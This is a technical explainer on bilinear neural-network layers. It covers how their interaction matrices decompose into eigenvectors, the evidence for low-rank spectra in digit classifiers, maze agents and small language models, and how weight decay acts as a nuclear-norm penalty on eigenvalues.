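# Low-rank eigenvalue spectra of bilinear layers, and whether their top eigenvectors are monosemantic

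## Bilinear layers, interaction matrices and eigenvectors

A bilinear layer is a neural-network layer that multiplies two linear maps of the same input element by element and then projects the result. Each output is a quadratic function of the input, meaning a weighted sum of products of pairs of input values. Each quadratic function corresponds to a symmetric matrix, which decomposes into eigenvectors, or directions in the input space. Each eigenvector has an eigenvalue that sets its weight, and the list of eigenvalues is the matrix's spectrum.

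This matters for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a trained network computes in terms of its internal parts. In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) trained networks with bilinear layers on images and text and decomposed their weights this way. Often a few eigenvalues were far larger than the rest, and their eigenvectors looked meaningful. In a handwritten-digit classifier, for example, many resembled pen strokes. They warn that nothing guarantees such an eigenvector is monosemantic, meaning that it responds to only one concept.

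### From the gated linear unit to the bilinear layer

Most current language models are transformers, which alternate attention layers with multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention layers move information between positions in a text, and MLPs transform the vector at each position separately. An ordinary MLP multiplies its input vector x by a matrix, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

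The gated linear unit (GLU) has two matrices, W and V, where the ordinary MLP has one before the nonlinearity. It computes

P((Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx)),

where σ is the nonlinear function, ⊙ stands for multiplication element by element, and P is a matrix that projects the product to the output. In the popular version SwiGLU, σ is the Swish function, z · sigmoid(βz), usually with β = 1. *Prox* (2026), a paper on speeding up such layers, lists Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral among the model families that use SwiGLU and describes it as the most widely adopted variant.

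Dropping σ leaves the bilinear layer:

P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx)).

Bilinear layers predate the transformer. Dauphin and colleagues, who introduced the GLU in 2016, attributed the bilinear form to a 2007 paper by Mnih and Hinton. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, credits the suggestion to Dauphin and colleagues.

Bilinear layers are closely related to SwiGLU layers. At β = 0 the sigmoid equals one half for every z, so Swish becomes z/2 and a SwiGLU layer becomes a bilinear layer, up to a factor of two. At β = 1 this holds approximately for small z. *ParGLU* (2026), which compares activation functions in language models, similarly notes that near zero the leading term of SwiGLU is second-order and comes from two independent projections. Farther from zero, the gate's curvature makes SwiGLU less similar to a bilinear layer.

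Each element of the product (Wx) ⊙ (Vx) is a hidden unit. Its value is (w·x)(v·x), where the weight vectors w and v are the same row of W and V respectively. In the small language model that Pearce and colleagues trained, x has 512 entries and each layer has 2,048 hidden units.

### The bilinear tensor and the interaction matrix

The value of a hidden unit can also take the form

(w·x)(v·x) = xᵀ(wvᵀ)x.

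Here wvᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is wᵢvⱼ, which is exactly the amount by which the product xᵢxⱼ counts towards the unit. Each hidden unit has such a matrix. The projection P then mixes the hidden units into outputs, so output k has a matrix of its own, with entries

b(k, i, j) = Σₕ P(k, h) W(h, i) V(h, j),

where h runs over the hidden units. Stacking these matrices, one for each output, gives a three-way array of numbers, the bilinear tensor. It contains everything the layer does. For a layer with 512 inputs, 512 outputs and 2,048 hidden units the tensor has about 134 million entries, while W, V and P together hold about 3.1 million weights, so the weights are a compact way of storing it and nobody needs to write it out in full.

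To study the tensor one piece at a time, one picks an output direction u, a vector along which to read the layer's output. In a digit classifier the natural choice is the direction that produces the logit of a class, its raw score before the model turns scores into probabilities. The output along u is a single number, and it equals xᵀQx with

Q = Wᵀ diag(Pᵀu) V.

The interaction matrix Q for u is the sum of the matrices wvᵀ of all hidden units, each multiplied by how strongly P maps that unit to u.

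Q need not be symmetric, but only its symmetric part affects xᵀQx. Any square matrix Q is the sum of a symmetric part ½(Q + Qᵀ) and an antisymmetric part A = ½(Q − Qᵀ), for which Aᵀ = −A. Since xᵀAx is a number, it equals its own transpose, xᵀAᵀx = −xᵀAx, so it must be zero. In elementary terms, x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ are the same product, so only the sum of the two matching entries of Q matters, and it can be split equally between them. From here on, Q means the symmetric version.

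Symmetrising also removes an ambiguity, since many different weights give the same layer. Swapping w and v in any hidden unit, or doubling w and halving v, leaves every output unchanged. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, use a classical result, the polarisation isomorphism, to show that two bilinear layers compute the same function exactly when their symmetrised tensors agree. The symmetric Q therefore depends only on the function the model learned, not on how training distributed that function over hidden units.

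### The eigendecomposition

An eigenvector of Q is a direction that Q stretches or flips without turning: Qvᵢ = λᵢvᵢ, where the number λᵢ is the eigenvalue. (The index tells the eigenvector vᵢ apart from the weight vector v of a hidden unit.) The spectral theorem states that a real symmetric matrix with d rows has d eigenvectors of length 1, all at right angles to one another, with real eigenvalues. It follows that

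Q = Σᵢ λᵢvᵢvᵢᵀ, and so xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢ·x)².

Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) introduced this way of decomposing bilinear layers in *Weight-based Decomposition*, the workshop paper that preceded the longer paper. The formula gives the layer's output along u exactly. It becomes approximate only when someone truncates it by keeping the top eigenvectors (those whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value) and setting the other eigenvalues to zero.

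In each term, the dot product vᵢ·x measures how far the input extends along the eigenvector, and squaring it discards the sign. Replacing vᵢ with −vᵢ therefore changes nothing, so the sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary. If an image model's eigenvector is drawn with blue for positive values and red for negative ones, the colours could be swapped. An image that matches only the blue regions or only the red ones produces a large term, while an image that matches both produces a small term because the two cancel before the squaring. Both papers compare this to XOR, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds.

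Since the square is never negative, an eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue can only raise the output along u, and one with a negative eigenvalue can only lower it. The size of the change depends on both the eigenvalue and the input. Even an eigenvector with a huge eigenvalue contributes nothing if no real input has a component along it, which is why the workshop paper ordered the eigenvectors in its main figure by their average contribution over the data. The eigenvector with the largest average contribution often also had the largest or second-largest eigenvalue, but the two orderings can differ.

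In the original coordinates, a quadratic function of 512 inputs has 131,328 distinct products, counting the squares. In the eigenvector basis it has only 512 squares and no cross terms. The main attraction of the method is that one can therefore work out what each eigenvector adds to the output without knowing which others are active.

The spectral theorem guarantees an orthogonal set of eigenvectors for any symmetric matrix, regardless of what the model has learned. This applies only within one interaction matrix, so the eigenvectors for the digit 3 are orthogonal to each other but need not be orthogonal to those for the digit 5.

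### One hidden unit by hand

A single hidden unit in two dimensions illustrates how eigenvectors relate to weights. With weight vectors w = (1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1, the unit computes x₁(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂) = 0.6x₁² + 0.8x₁x₂. Its matrix wvᵀ has rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 0), and the symmetric part has rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0).

The eigenvalues of the symmetric part of wvᵀ are, for any w and v,

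(w·v ± |w||v|)/2.

Here w·v = 0.6, so the eigenvalues are (0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.8 and (0.6 − 1)/2 = −0.2. The eigenvectors are (2, 1)/√5 and (1, −2)/√5. As a check, the input x = (1, 1) gives w·x = 1 and v·x = 1.4, so the unit's value is 1 × 1.4 = 1.4. The squared dot products of x with the eigenvectors are 1.8 and 0.2, and weighting them by the eigenvalues gives the same value, 0.8 × 1.8 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 1.4.

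This follows from the identity ab = ¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)². Setting a = w·x and b = v·x turns the product into a difference of two squares, one along w + v and one along w − v. When w and v have equal length, these two directions are perpendicular and are the eigenvectors. If the lengths differ, scaling one vector up and the other down by the same factor makes them equal without changing the product. The top eigenvector lies halfway between w and v, about 27 degrees from each.

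A hidden unit with weight vectors w and v yields two eigenvectors, neither of which is w or v. If w detected one concept and v another, the unit would respond to their combination, while the eigenvectors would be the sum and the difference of the two detectors. But if w and v point the same way, the unit has only one nonzero eigenvalue, and its eigenvector is that shared direction. When w and v are perpendicular, the eigenvalues are equal in size and opposite in sign. This is nearly the case for a unit whose w and v are unrelated, because unrelated vectors in a space of several hundred dimensions are close to perpendicular. A full interaction matrix sums the contributions of many units, and its eigenvectors are generally not those of any single unit.

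### Biases

Many layers add a constant vector, called a bias, after each linear map, so the product becomes (Wx + b) ⊙ (Vx + c). Appending a 1 to the input and attaching b to W and c to V as extra columns makes the layer purely quadratic in the longer input (x, 1), so the eigendecomposition applies as before. The expanded product contains pairwise interactions, terms linear in x, and a constant.

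Without biases, the layer has no linear terms and gives the same output for x and −x. Pearce and colleagues left biases out of most of their models and found that performance did not suffer. They kept biases for a toy task where the model had to decide whether an image was similar enough to a fixed target. That decision needs a threshold, and the biases helped a great deal.

### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

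Whether an eigenvector is meaningful depends on how the network represents concepts. A common working assumption is that it represents each concept along a direction in a layer's input space, called a feature direction. The more strongly the concept is present, the further the input vector extends in that direction. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, presents this as a first approximation to how networks are organised.

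A direction, or a unit that reads one, is monosemantic if it responds to only one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. For example, an eigenvector that responded only to a digit's top stroke would be monosemantic, but it would be polysemantic if it also responded to an unrelated smudge in a corner. Looking at a picture of a direction is not enough to show that it is monosemantic.

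In superposition, a model stores more feature directions than it has dimensions. A 512-dimensional space has at most 512 mutually orthogonal directions, so a model that represents more than 512 concepts in it must let some directions overlap. In a plane, three directions can sit 120 degrees apart. A vector of length 1 along the first then has a component of −0.5 along each of the others, even though neither of those concepts is present. Sharkey notes that a function such as ReLU can remove small amounts of this interference, and that the MLP layers of language models are thought to rely heavily on superposition. If they do, a layer's feature directions cannot all be orthogonal, unlike the eigenvectors of a single interaction matrix.

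A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained to find feature directions in superposition. It takes a model's activations, the vectors that pass through one of its layers, and rewrites each as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. For their small language model, Pearce and colleagues used dictionaries of 2,048 directions, four times the model's width of 512, and allowed 30 directions at a time. A layer in the middle of a language model has no class logits to serve as the output direction u, so they took u from the SAE. Because an SAE learns from data, their analysis of the language model does not rely on weights alone, a limitation they acknowledge.

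### Why anyone builds bilinear layers, and what they cost

In 2023, before anyone had applied the eigendecomposition to bilinear layers, Sharkey proposed using them for interpretability because ordinary MLPs are hard to analyse. An ordinary MLP's hidden activations can be written as m(x) ⊙ (Wx), where m(x) is a list of multipliers. With ReLU, each multiplier is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. Understanding the layer requires knowing how the multipliers depend on the input, but in general the only way to find them is to run the network. In a bilinear layer, the multipliers are a second linear map of x.

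When the input is a sum of features, such as a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ (each d is a feature direction and each a its strength), a bilinear layer's output is a sum over pairs of features. Each pair contributes a fixed vector, which researchers can read off the tensor, multiplied by the two strengths. In an ordinary MLP, the effect of one feature can depend on all the others at once, in a way that can't be split into a sum. Sharkey hoped that bilinear layers would let researchers study how a layer constructs features from a manageable set of ingredients, without having to list every feature in a model, which might have exponentially many. Sharkey calls this part of the note speculative, and the note contains no experiments on trained models.

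An architecture that is easier to interpret is of little use if it performs badly, but the evidence for bilinear layers is fairly encouraging. Shazeer trained transformers of equal size and compute to fill in missing stretches of web text, and measured log-perplexity, an average prediction error, on held-out text. The bilinear version reached 1.648, against 1.677 for ReLU and 1.636 for SwiGLU. Each design had only one full run, but repeated shorter runs of the same design varied by 0.003 to 0.010. The bilinear version's advantage over ReLU is much larger than that spread. Its deficit against SwiGLU is only slightly larger, though SwiGLU also did better in the shorter runs.

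Pearce and colleagues repeated the comparison with six-layer models of about 30 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. After the same number of passes through the data, the bilinear model had a loss of 1.337 and the SwiGLU model 1.321. The SwiGLU model needed 6% fewer passes to reach the bilinear model's final loss. With equal training time, the losses were nearly equal (1.337 and 1.336) because a bilinear layer requires less computation at each step, though they note that better-optimised code could change this. They also converted TinyLlama, a SwiGLU model with 1.1 billion parameters, to a bilinear model by gradually lowering β to zero during further training on about 400 million tokens (word fragments). Its final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that kept its gate, and the gap was still shrinking when training stopped.

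In a newer test, described in the LessWrong post *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, Riggs (2026) trained four models of about 500 million parameters on web text and recorded how much data each needed to reach a given loss. Swapping SwiGLU for a bilinear layer made practically no difference. Riggs also replaced the attention mechanism with a polynomial version, and the model with both changes needed about 4% more data. These variants had done much worse in earlier runs at a smaller size. Riggs does not take the improvement as a sign that they scale better, and suspects that the borrowed training settings suited standard attention at the smaller size. Given these and other caveats, such as the extra parameters in the new attention mechanism, Riggs estimates that the variant is between 15% worse and 10% better than the standard one.

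The largest model in any of these comparisons has 1.1 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The method of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also requires polynomial layers, and they name this requirement as its main limitation because it excludes most state-of-the-art architectures.

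## What a low-rank spectrum is and how often it is found

The eigendecomposition writes a layer's output along one direction as a sum of squares, but 512 squares are a lot to inspect. The decomposition becomes useful when a few terms account for most of the sum. Pearce and colleagues report that this often happens in trained bilinear layers, and they call such spectra low-rank. Researchers use "low-rank" for at least four different measurements, and a layer that is low-rank by one may not be by another.

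### Four meanings of low rank

The exact rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero eigenvalues. Training almost never makes an eigenvalue exactly zero, so a trained interaction matrix usually has full exact rank unless the architecture limits the rank. This is true even if most of its eigenvalues are too small to matter.

The effective rank counts eigenvalues according to their size. It is the square of the sum of absolute eigenvalues, divided by the sum of squared eigenvalues:

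(Σᵢ|λᵢ|)² / Σᵢλᵢ².

If k eigenvalues have the same size and the rest are zero, the effective rank is k. Eigenvalues of 4, 2, 1 and 1 give 8²/(16 + 4 + 1 + 1) = 64/22, or about 2.9, although the exact rank is 4. Pearce and colleagues use this formula to compare digit classifiers trained with different amounts of weight decay and input noise, both of which shift the effective rank. Many tiny eigenvalues can inflate it. With one eigenvalue of 1 and 511 of 0.01, the effective rank is about 36, even though the large eigenvalue accounts for 95% of the sum of squares.

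Accuracy after truncation measures behaviour instead. Researchers truncate the interaction matrix of each output and test the model again to see how many eigenvectors the task needs, which may be far fewer than the matrix has. A classifier picks the class with the largest logit, so truncation could change logits of 9, 2 and 1 into 5, 4 and 1 without changing the answer.

Correlation is useful for outputs that have no right answer, such as the activation of an SAE feature. Researchers compute the exact output and the truncated sum for many inputs, then measure how closely the two rise and fall together. Correlation does not depend on overall scale or constant offsets, so an approximation that is always a tenth of the true output has a correlation of 1.

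### Best for the matrix, but not always for the data

Truncating Q by absolute eigenvalue gives the closest matrix to Q of a given rank, measured by the sum of squared differences between matching entries. Rotating the coordinates does not change that sum. In the coordinates of the eigenvectors, Q is diagonal with its eigenvalues as the diagonal entries, so setting some eigenvalues to zero produces an error equal to the sum of their squares. The error is smallest when the dropped eigenvalues are the smallest in absolute value. By the Eckart–Young theorem, no other matrix of the same rank does better, even one built from different directions. With eigenvalues of 4, 2, 1 and 1, keeping the top two leaves an error of 2 out of a total sum of squares of 22.

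For any input of length 1, the error in the truncated output is also at most the largest absolute value among the dropped eigenvalues, which is 1 in this example.

Neither guarantee accounts for which inputs occur. On average, an eigenvector adds λ times the mean of (v·x)² to the output. Suppose one eigenvector has λ = 1 and a mean (v·x)² of 0.01, while another has λ = 0.3 and a mean of 1. The first adds 0.01 on average and the second adds 0.3, so keeping only the top eigenvector would lose nearly all of the average output.

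Doing better requires an assumption about the data. If the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and vary equally in all directions, the variance of the truncation error is proportional to the sum of squared entries in the error matrix. Truncating by eigenvalue is then also best for the data, apart from a constant offset. If the inputs vary more in some directions than others, the same reasoning applies to the rescaled matrix C^½QC^½, where C is the covariance matrix of the inputs. When the two eigenvectors in the example are independent directions of variation, rescaling changes their eigenvalues from 1 and 0.3 to 0.01 and 0.3, which puts them in the right order.

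Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, use a data-based standard of this kind to approximate ordinary MLPs. They derive formulas for the quadratic function with the smallest mean squared error over Gaussian inputs with the data's mean and covariance. For digit images, they refine the fit on samples from a mixture of Gaussians that imitates the dataset, and the quadratic functions explain over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs even at the end of training. Each of these functions has an interaction matrix that researchers can decompose into eigenvectors. However, the result depends on assumptions about the inputs, which an analysis of a bilinear layer's weights does not require.

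Effective rank also depends on the coordinates. The digit classifiers of Pearce and colleagues use a linear embedding E to map the pixels to the bilinear layer's input, and the published eigenvalues are those of Q, which acts on that input. In pixel coordinates, the same quadratic function has the matrix EᵀQE. Its exact rank can't be higher than Q's, but its eigenvalues, and so its effective rank, are generally different.

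### What to compare a spectrum with

The interaction matrices in Pearce and colleagues' digit classifiers and later small language model could have had many more than ten important eigenvalues, so the architectures did not force the spectra to be low-rank. Each hidden unit contributes a matrix with at most two nonzero eigenvalues, and the rank of a sum of matrices is at most the sum of their ranks. With h hidden units and input dimension d, the rank of an interaction matrix is therefore at most 2h or d, whichever is smaller. In the digit classifiers of the workshop paper, d and h are both 300, so the rank can be as high as 300. In the language model, d is 512 and h is 2,048, so the rank can be as high as 512.

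*Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg, 2024) provides a counterexample. They trained a game-playing agent to find cheese in mazes, using convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position of an image. Their bilinear version has no projection P, so each output channel is a single hidden unit. As the bound requires, each channel's spectrum had only two nonzero eigenvalues. Keeping only the top two eigenvectors per channel in the last convolutional layer did not change the agent's performance, because it removed nothing.

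A random matrix provides another comparison. The eigenvalues of a large symmetric matrix with independent random entries follow Wigner's semicircle law, so their distribution is shaped like a half-circle between −R and R, for some radius R. Their mean absolute value is 4R/3π and their mean square is R²/4. The effective rank is d times the square of the mean absolute value, divided by the mean square, which comes to 64d/9π², or about 0.72d. That is roughly 369 for d = 512 and 216 for d = 300.

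An untrained bilinear layer can give a somewhat lower figure if a few hidden units happen to have large weights in P. With Gaussian weights throughout and as many hidden units as inputs, a calculation for large d gives about 0.55d, or 165 for d = 300. The figure rises towards 0.72d as the ratio of hidden units to inputs grows. Either way, random weights would produce far more than around ten important eigenvalues.

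### Digit and clothing classifiers

The clearest evidence for low rank comes from small image classifiers with a linear embedding, one bilinear layer and a linear output layer that produces ten logits. Pearce and colleagues trained them on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of ten kinds of clothing. In the longer paper, they plotted the 20 largest positive and 20 largest negative eigenvalues of several digits for a model of width 512. Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues looked large enough to matter, though this is a judgement from the plots, not the result of a numerical cutoff. A toy model trained to compare images with a fixed target had only one large eigenvalue, with the rest at or near zero.

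In the workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues measured how many eigenvectors a digit classifier needs. Keeping only ten of the 300 eigenvectors for each digit, counting both positive and negative ones, reduced validation accuracy by less than 1%. The loss shrank roughly exponentially as they kept more, which suggests that the size of an eigenvalue is a reasonable guide to its importance in this task. But a loss of nearly 1% would still matter, because the models classified about 98% of the images correctly to begin with, and an extra percentage point of errors would mean about 50% more mistakes.

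In the longer paper, they repeated the test with models of several widths, averaging over five training runs for each. A handful of eigenvectors was enough to bring the loss in accuracy down to about 0.01%, or one image in a test set of 10,000. Narrower models tended to have lower-rank spectra, but models that kept the same small number of eigenvectors reached very similar accuracy regardless of width. This suggests that the number of eigenvectors needed depends more on the task than on the size of the layer.

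Truncation must keep eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues as well as positive ones. In one example from the longer paper, a badly drawn 5 produced about equal positive contributions to the logits for 5, 6 and 8. The model classified it correctly only because the eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues lowered the logit for 5 less than the other two. Ranking eigenvalues by absolute value keeps the large ones of either sign.

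Each digit has its own interaction matrix, so a classifier that keeps ten eigenvectors per digit can still use up to 100 different directions in a 300-dimensional space. The low rank applies to each output separately, and the layer as a whole may be much more complicated. MNIST is also an easy task, which even a linear model handles reasonably well. The published truncation results cover only digits; for clothing, the evidence consists of spectra and images of eigenvectors.

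Abohwo and Mosen (2025) found similar spectra in a closely related layer. In *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, they put back a mild nonlinearity in the gate, using a function that leaves small values almost unchanged and flattens out for large ones. They decomposed the weights as if the gate were absent. For each of the digits 5 to 9, the first few eigenvectors were consistently much more important than the rest, and the most important ones had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with those of a bilinear layer, where 1 means the same direction. This supports the original finding for digits, although the decomposition no longer reproduces the layer's output exactly, and they do not report effective ranks.

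### Networks with more than one layer

In a network with two bilinear layers, the decomposition has to run backwards. Pearce and colleagues do this in the workshop paper by starting from the logit of a digit and finding the eigenvectors of the second layer's interaction matrix. Each of these is a direction in the output of the first layer, so it can serve as the output direction u for that layer and yields a full set of first-layer eigenvectors of its own. If λᵢ is an eigenvalue of the second layer, and μᵢⱼ and vᵢⱼ are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors that belong to it in the first, the logit is

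Σᵢ λᵢ (Σⱼ μᵢⱼ(vᵢⱼ·x)²)².

In a single layer, one can read each eigenvector's contribution separately. A second layer only partly preserves this simplification, because it squares a whole sum and so brings back products between different first-layer eigenvectors.

In a two-layer MNIST model, the second-layer spectrum for a digit typically had one large positive and one large negative eigenvalue. A model of width 300 has 300 second-layer eigenvectors per digit, each with 300 first-layer eigenvectors, or 90,000 first-layer eigenvectors in all. Following only the two prominent second-layer eigenvectors would leave 600, and keeping ten for each of those two would leave 20. The workshop paper does not report how accurate the model would be after such pruning. The full tree of eigenvectors grows exponentially with the number of layers, and a third layer would bring the total to 27 million. Pearce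 and colleagues expect that the full tree will not scale to large models without improvements to the method.

Looking at each layer separately can also miss structure in the network as a whole. Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, 2025) trained a network with three bilinear layers of width 256 on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, and reached about 85% accuracy. They measured the effective dimension, or how many dimensions matter, at each of the four connections between successive parts of the network. A standard matrix decomposition of each part separately gave about 83, 166, 101 and 229, so none of the parts was low-rank by itself.

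They then used a decomposition that accounts for how the rest of the network uses each direction, and the corresponding figures fell to about 2, 3, 13 and 6. These are so low partly because a constant input, which serves as the bias, dominates most of the connections. Without it, all four figures are about 14. The researchers could remove around 70% of the dimensions without losing accuracy, and about 90% with a small loss.

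These dimensions are shared by all ten classes, so they aren't directly comparable with the spectrum of a single output, but they do show that a layer can have many large components that make little difference to the final answer. The tail of a spectrum can still matter for individual images. In one case that Dooms and colleagues examined, a feature for the digit 9 made the largest positive contribution for an image of a 3, but many small negative contributions to the 9 together outweighed it, and the network classified the image as a 3.

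For the layer that chooses the maze agent's actions, Oozeer and colleagues found one very large positive eigenvalue and many others that were also relevant, which they describe as a dense spectrum. Yet the agent still solved nearly 100% of mazes in a truncation test that kept only one eigenvector per action. An agent only needs to choose good enough moves, so it can tolerate large errors in the values behind them. This kind of test can also be easy to pass. In the same study, the agent could still solve mazes after the researchers disabled the last convolutional layer, though it needed more steps on average.

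### Language models

The evidence for language models is weaker because nobody has published a survey of their spectra. Pearce and colleagues tested how well a few eigenvectors approximate the activations of SAE features in three bilinear transformers. One has 6 layers and 33 million parameters and was trained on TinyStories. The other two were trained on web text; one has 12 layers and 162 million parameters, and the other has 16 layers and 335 million parameters. In each model, they trained an SAE on the output of an MLP layer about two-thirds of the way through to get the output directions.

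With a single eigenvector, the correlation between the approximation and the feature's actual activation averaged around 0.65. It rose steadily with more eigenvectors, and with two, most features had a correlation above 0.75. These correlations are striking given that the interaction matrices have hundreds of eigenvectors, but the approximations are still far from complete. Even after the best possible rescaling, an approximation with a correlation of 0.65 explains about 42% of the variance, and one with a correlation of 0.75 about 56%.

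They calculated these correlations only over inputs where the feature was active, to focus on large activations, which they consider more meaningful. If an SAE has 2,048 features and allows 30 to be active at a time, a feature is active on about 1.5% of tokens on average. The calculation leaves out the other 98.5%, so it can't show whether the approximation is also high when the feature is inactive. Suppose the approximation tracks a feature perfectly on the 100 tokens where the feature is active, but is just as large on 500 others where it is not. The correlation over active inputs would be 1, even though five out of six high values would be wrong.

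Leaving out the inactive inputs is partly justified. The SAE keeps only the 30 strongest features for each token, so whether a feature is active depends partly on competing features, which its own interaction matrix doesn't account for. Restricting the range of values can also lower a correlation, but Pearce and colleagues report that correlations are generally lower for inactive features, which they attribute to noise. A fuller test would also count how often the approximation is large when the feature is inactive.

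Even a perfect correlation would not prove that the spectrum is low-rank. For example, an interaction matrix with one eigenvalue of 1.01 and 511 eigenvalues of 1 has an effective rank of almost exactly 512. If all the inputs that activate the feature point in the same direction and differ only in strength, the output is proportional to the square of that strength. The top eigenvector's contribution is too, unless the eigenvector is perpendicular to the inputs, and the correlation is therefore 1. Real inputs vary more than this, but those that activate the same feature presumably have a good deal in common, so some of the measured correlation may come from the data and not from the weights.

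The results also depend on the SAE. In a separate experiment on the 335-million-parameter model, Pearce and colleagues trained five SAEs for different lengths of time, each with a dictionary sixteen times the model's width. The mean correlation with two eigenvectors ranged from 0.17 for the shortest training to 0.59 for the longest. The language model's weights were the same in all five cases, and only the output directions changed. Any figure for how low-rank a language model's layer is therefore depends on the output directions as well as the layer.

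The spectra themselves would be more direct evidence. Pearce and colleagues show the spectrum of one feature in the smallest model, which is at the centre of their circuit for negated sentiment, and compare it with that of a random symmetric matrix whose entries have the same standard deviation. Two eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, stand out from the rest. This is what a low-rank spectrum should look like, but they chose the circuit by hand as a good illustration. Comparing the effective ranks of a large random sample of features with the random baseline would show how typical it is.

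### Larger and newer models

No spectra of larger bilinear language models appear to have been published. Riggs's post *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant* and the work on the bilinear version of TinyLlama report how well such models predict text but don't report their eigenvalues. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) points out that gated layers with a nonlinearity remain the default in deployed systems, so most large models have no bilinear tensor to decompose.

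Recent work on attention, a different component, gives a hint that low rank may be common in larger models. An attention head uses a matrix to score how relevant one token is to another, so the score is a product of two different vectors and not a quadratic function of one. O'Desky (2026), in *On Attention Heads and Bilinear Forms*, summarises each matrix by a few coordinate-independent numbers and finds that in trained large language models these numbers cluster near the values for rank-one matrices.

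The architecture explains part of this because it limits the rank of these matrices. In TinyLlama, for example, each head works with 64 dimensions in a model of width 2,048, so the rank cannot exceed 64. That limit alone does not explain why the matrices cluster near rank one. The MLP layers of the same models have no comparable limit, so their spectra could look quite different.

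## Why the spectra come out low-rank

With random weights, each output of a bilinear layer would have well over a hundred important eigenvalues. The architecture allows a trained layer to keep that many, so it does not explain why Pearce and colleagues found only a few large ones. The tasks may require only a few directions. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, could remove the rest, or gradient descent starting from small weights might never create them. In language models, the result could also depend on which output directions researchers decompose. Several of these explanations could be true at once. The relevant theorems concern simplified networks, and only a few experiments have tested any of the explanations on trained bilinear layers.

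### Tasks that need few directions

For the task to explain a low-rank spectrum, a few squares must be enough to solve it, and training must add little beyond them.

The toy task of comparing images with a fixed target meets both conditions. The target was a handwritten 1, and the correct answer was "true" if an image resembled either the target or its complement, in which light and dark are exchanged. A single eigenvector can detect both if it is positive where the target is bright and negative elsewhere. Its dot product with the target is then large and positive, its dot product with the complement is large and negative, and squaring makes both large and positive. Pearce and colleagues found that the trained model had one large eigenvalue, whose eigenvector computed this similarity. Two other eigenvectors, with much smaller eigenvalues, seemed to overfit the training images, and they disappeared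 with stronger regularisation (measures that discourage overfitting).

Other simple tasks need two eigenvectors. If an output should be large only when two conditions both hold, a layer can multiply a measurement of one by a measurement of the other. When the two measurements use perpendicular directions, the product has one positive and one negative eigenvalue of equal size. The negated-sentiment feature has a similar spectrum, with two outliers of similar size and opposite sign.

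Making a task harder should then raise the rank, and in one experiment it did. Pearce and colleagues trained digit classifiers on images shifted by up to about seven pixels in each direction. These models had several similar eigenvectors at different positions for a pattern where the original models had one, and their spectra had a higher rank. This makes sense because a stroke that can appear in several separate places needs a detector for each. The paper doesn't give effective ranks for this change, and it reports no change in rank for rotated or blurred images.

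The weaker premise is that training adds little else. At width 512, the interaction matrix for a digit has 131,328 free coefficients, while MNIST has 60,000 training images. Each image's logit is a linear function of those coefficients, so it fixes at most one combination of them. That leaves at least 71,328 independent combinations that could be added to the matrix without changing any training image's logit, and most such additions would raise the rank. The training data can therefore explain why a few eigenvalues are large, but not why the others are small. A bilinear form alone doesn't keep them small either, since bilinear autoencoders trained without a rank constraint end up with nearly full-rank matrices.

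### Weight decay as a penalty on eigenvalues

In its idealised form, weight decay is an L2 penalty, a term added to the training loss that is proportional to the sum of squared weights. In a bilinear layer, this can amount to a penalty on the eigenvalues.

Suppose a layer has one output, its output weights are fixed at 1 or −1, and the penalty is τ/2 times the sum of |w|² + |v|² over all hidden units. Apart from the sign, each unit contributes a matrix with eigenvalues (w·v ± |w||v|)/2. The larger is never negative and the smaller is never positive, so their absolute values add up to |w||v|. In the unit worked out by hand earlier, the eigenvalues are 0.8 and −0.2, and their absolute values add up to 1, which equals |w||v|.

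The sum of the absolute eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix is its nuclear norm. The nuclear norm of a sum of matrices is at most the sum of their nuclear norms, and |w||v| is at most half of |w|² + |v|². Hence

Σᵢ|λᵢ| ≤ Σₕ|wₕ||vₕ| ≤ ½Σₕ(|wₕ|² + |vₕ|²),

and no choice of weights can produce Q at a lower cost than its nuclear norm. One choice costs exactly that much. It gives each eigenvector its own hidden unit and sets both of the unit's weight vectors to √|λᵢ|vᵢ, reversing one of them if necessary to get the right sign. If the layer has enough hidden units, minimising the loss plus the L2 penalty over the weights is therefore the same problem as minimising the loss plus τΣᵢ|λᵢ| over all symmetric matrices Q.

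*The Nuclear Route* (Erba, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) proves this equivalence for quadratic networks, whose hidden units compute (w·x)². In its main result all output weights are positive, so the matrix can't have negative eigenvalues. An appendix extends the proof to output weights fixed at 1 or −1, with at least as many units of each sign as there are inputs. A bilinear layer doesn't need this condition on signs, because reversing one of a unit's two weight vectors changes the sign of its output.

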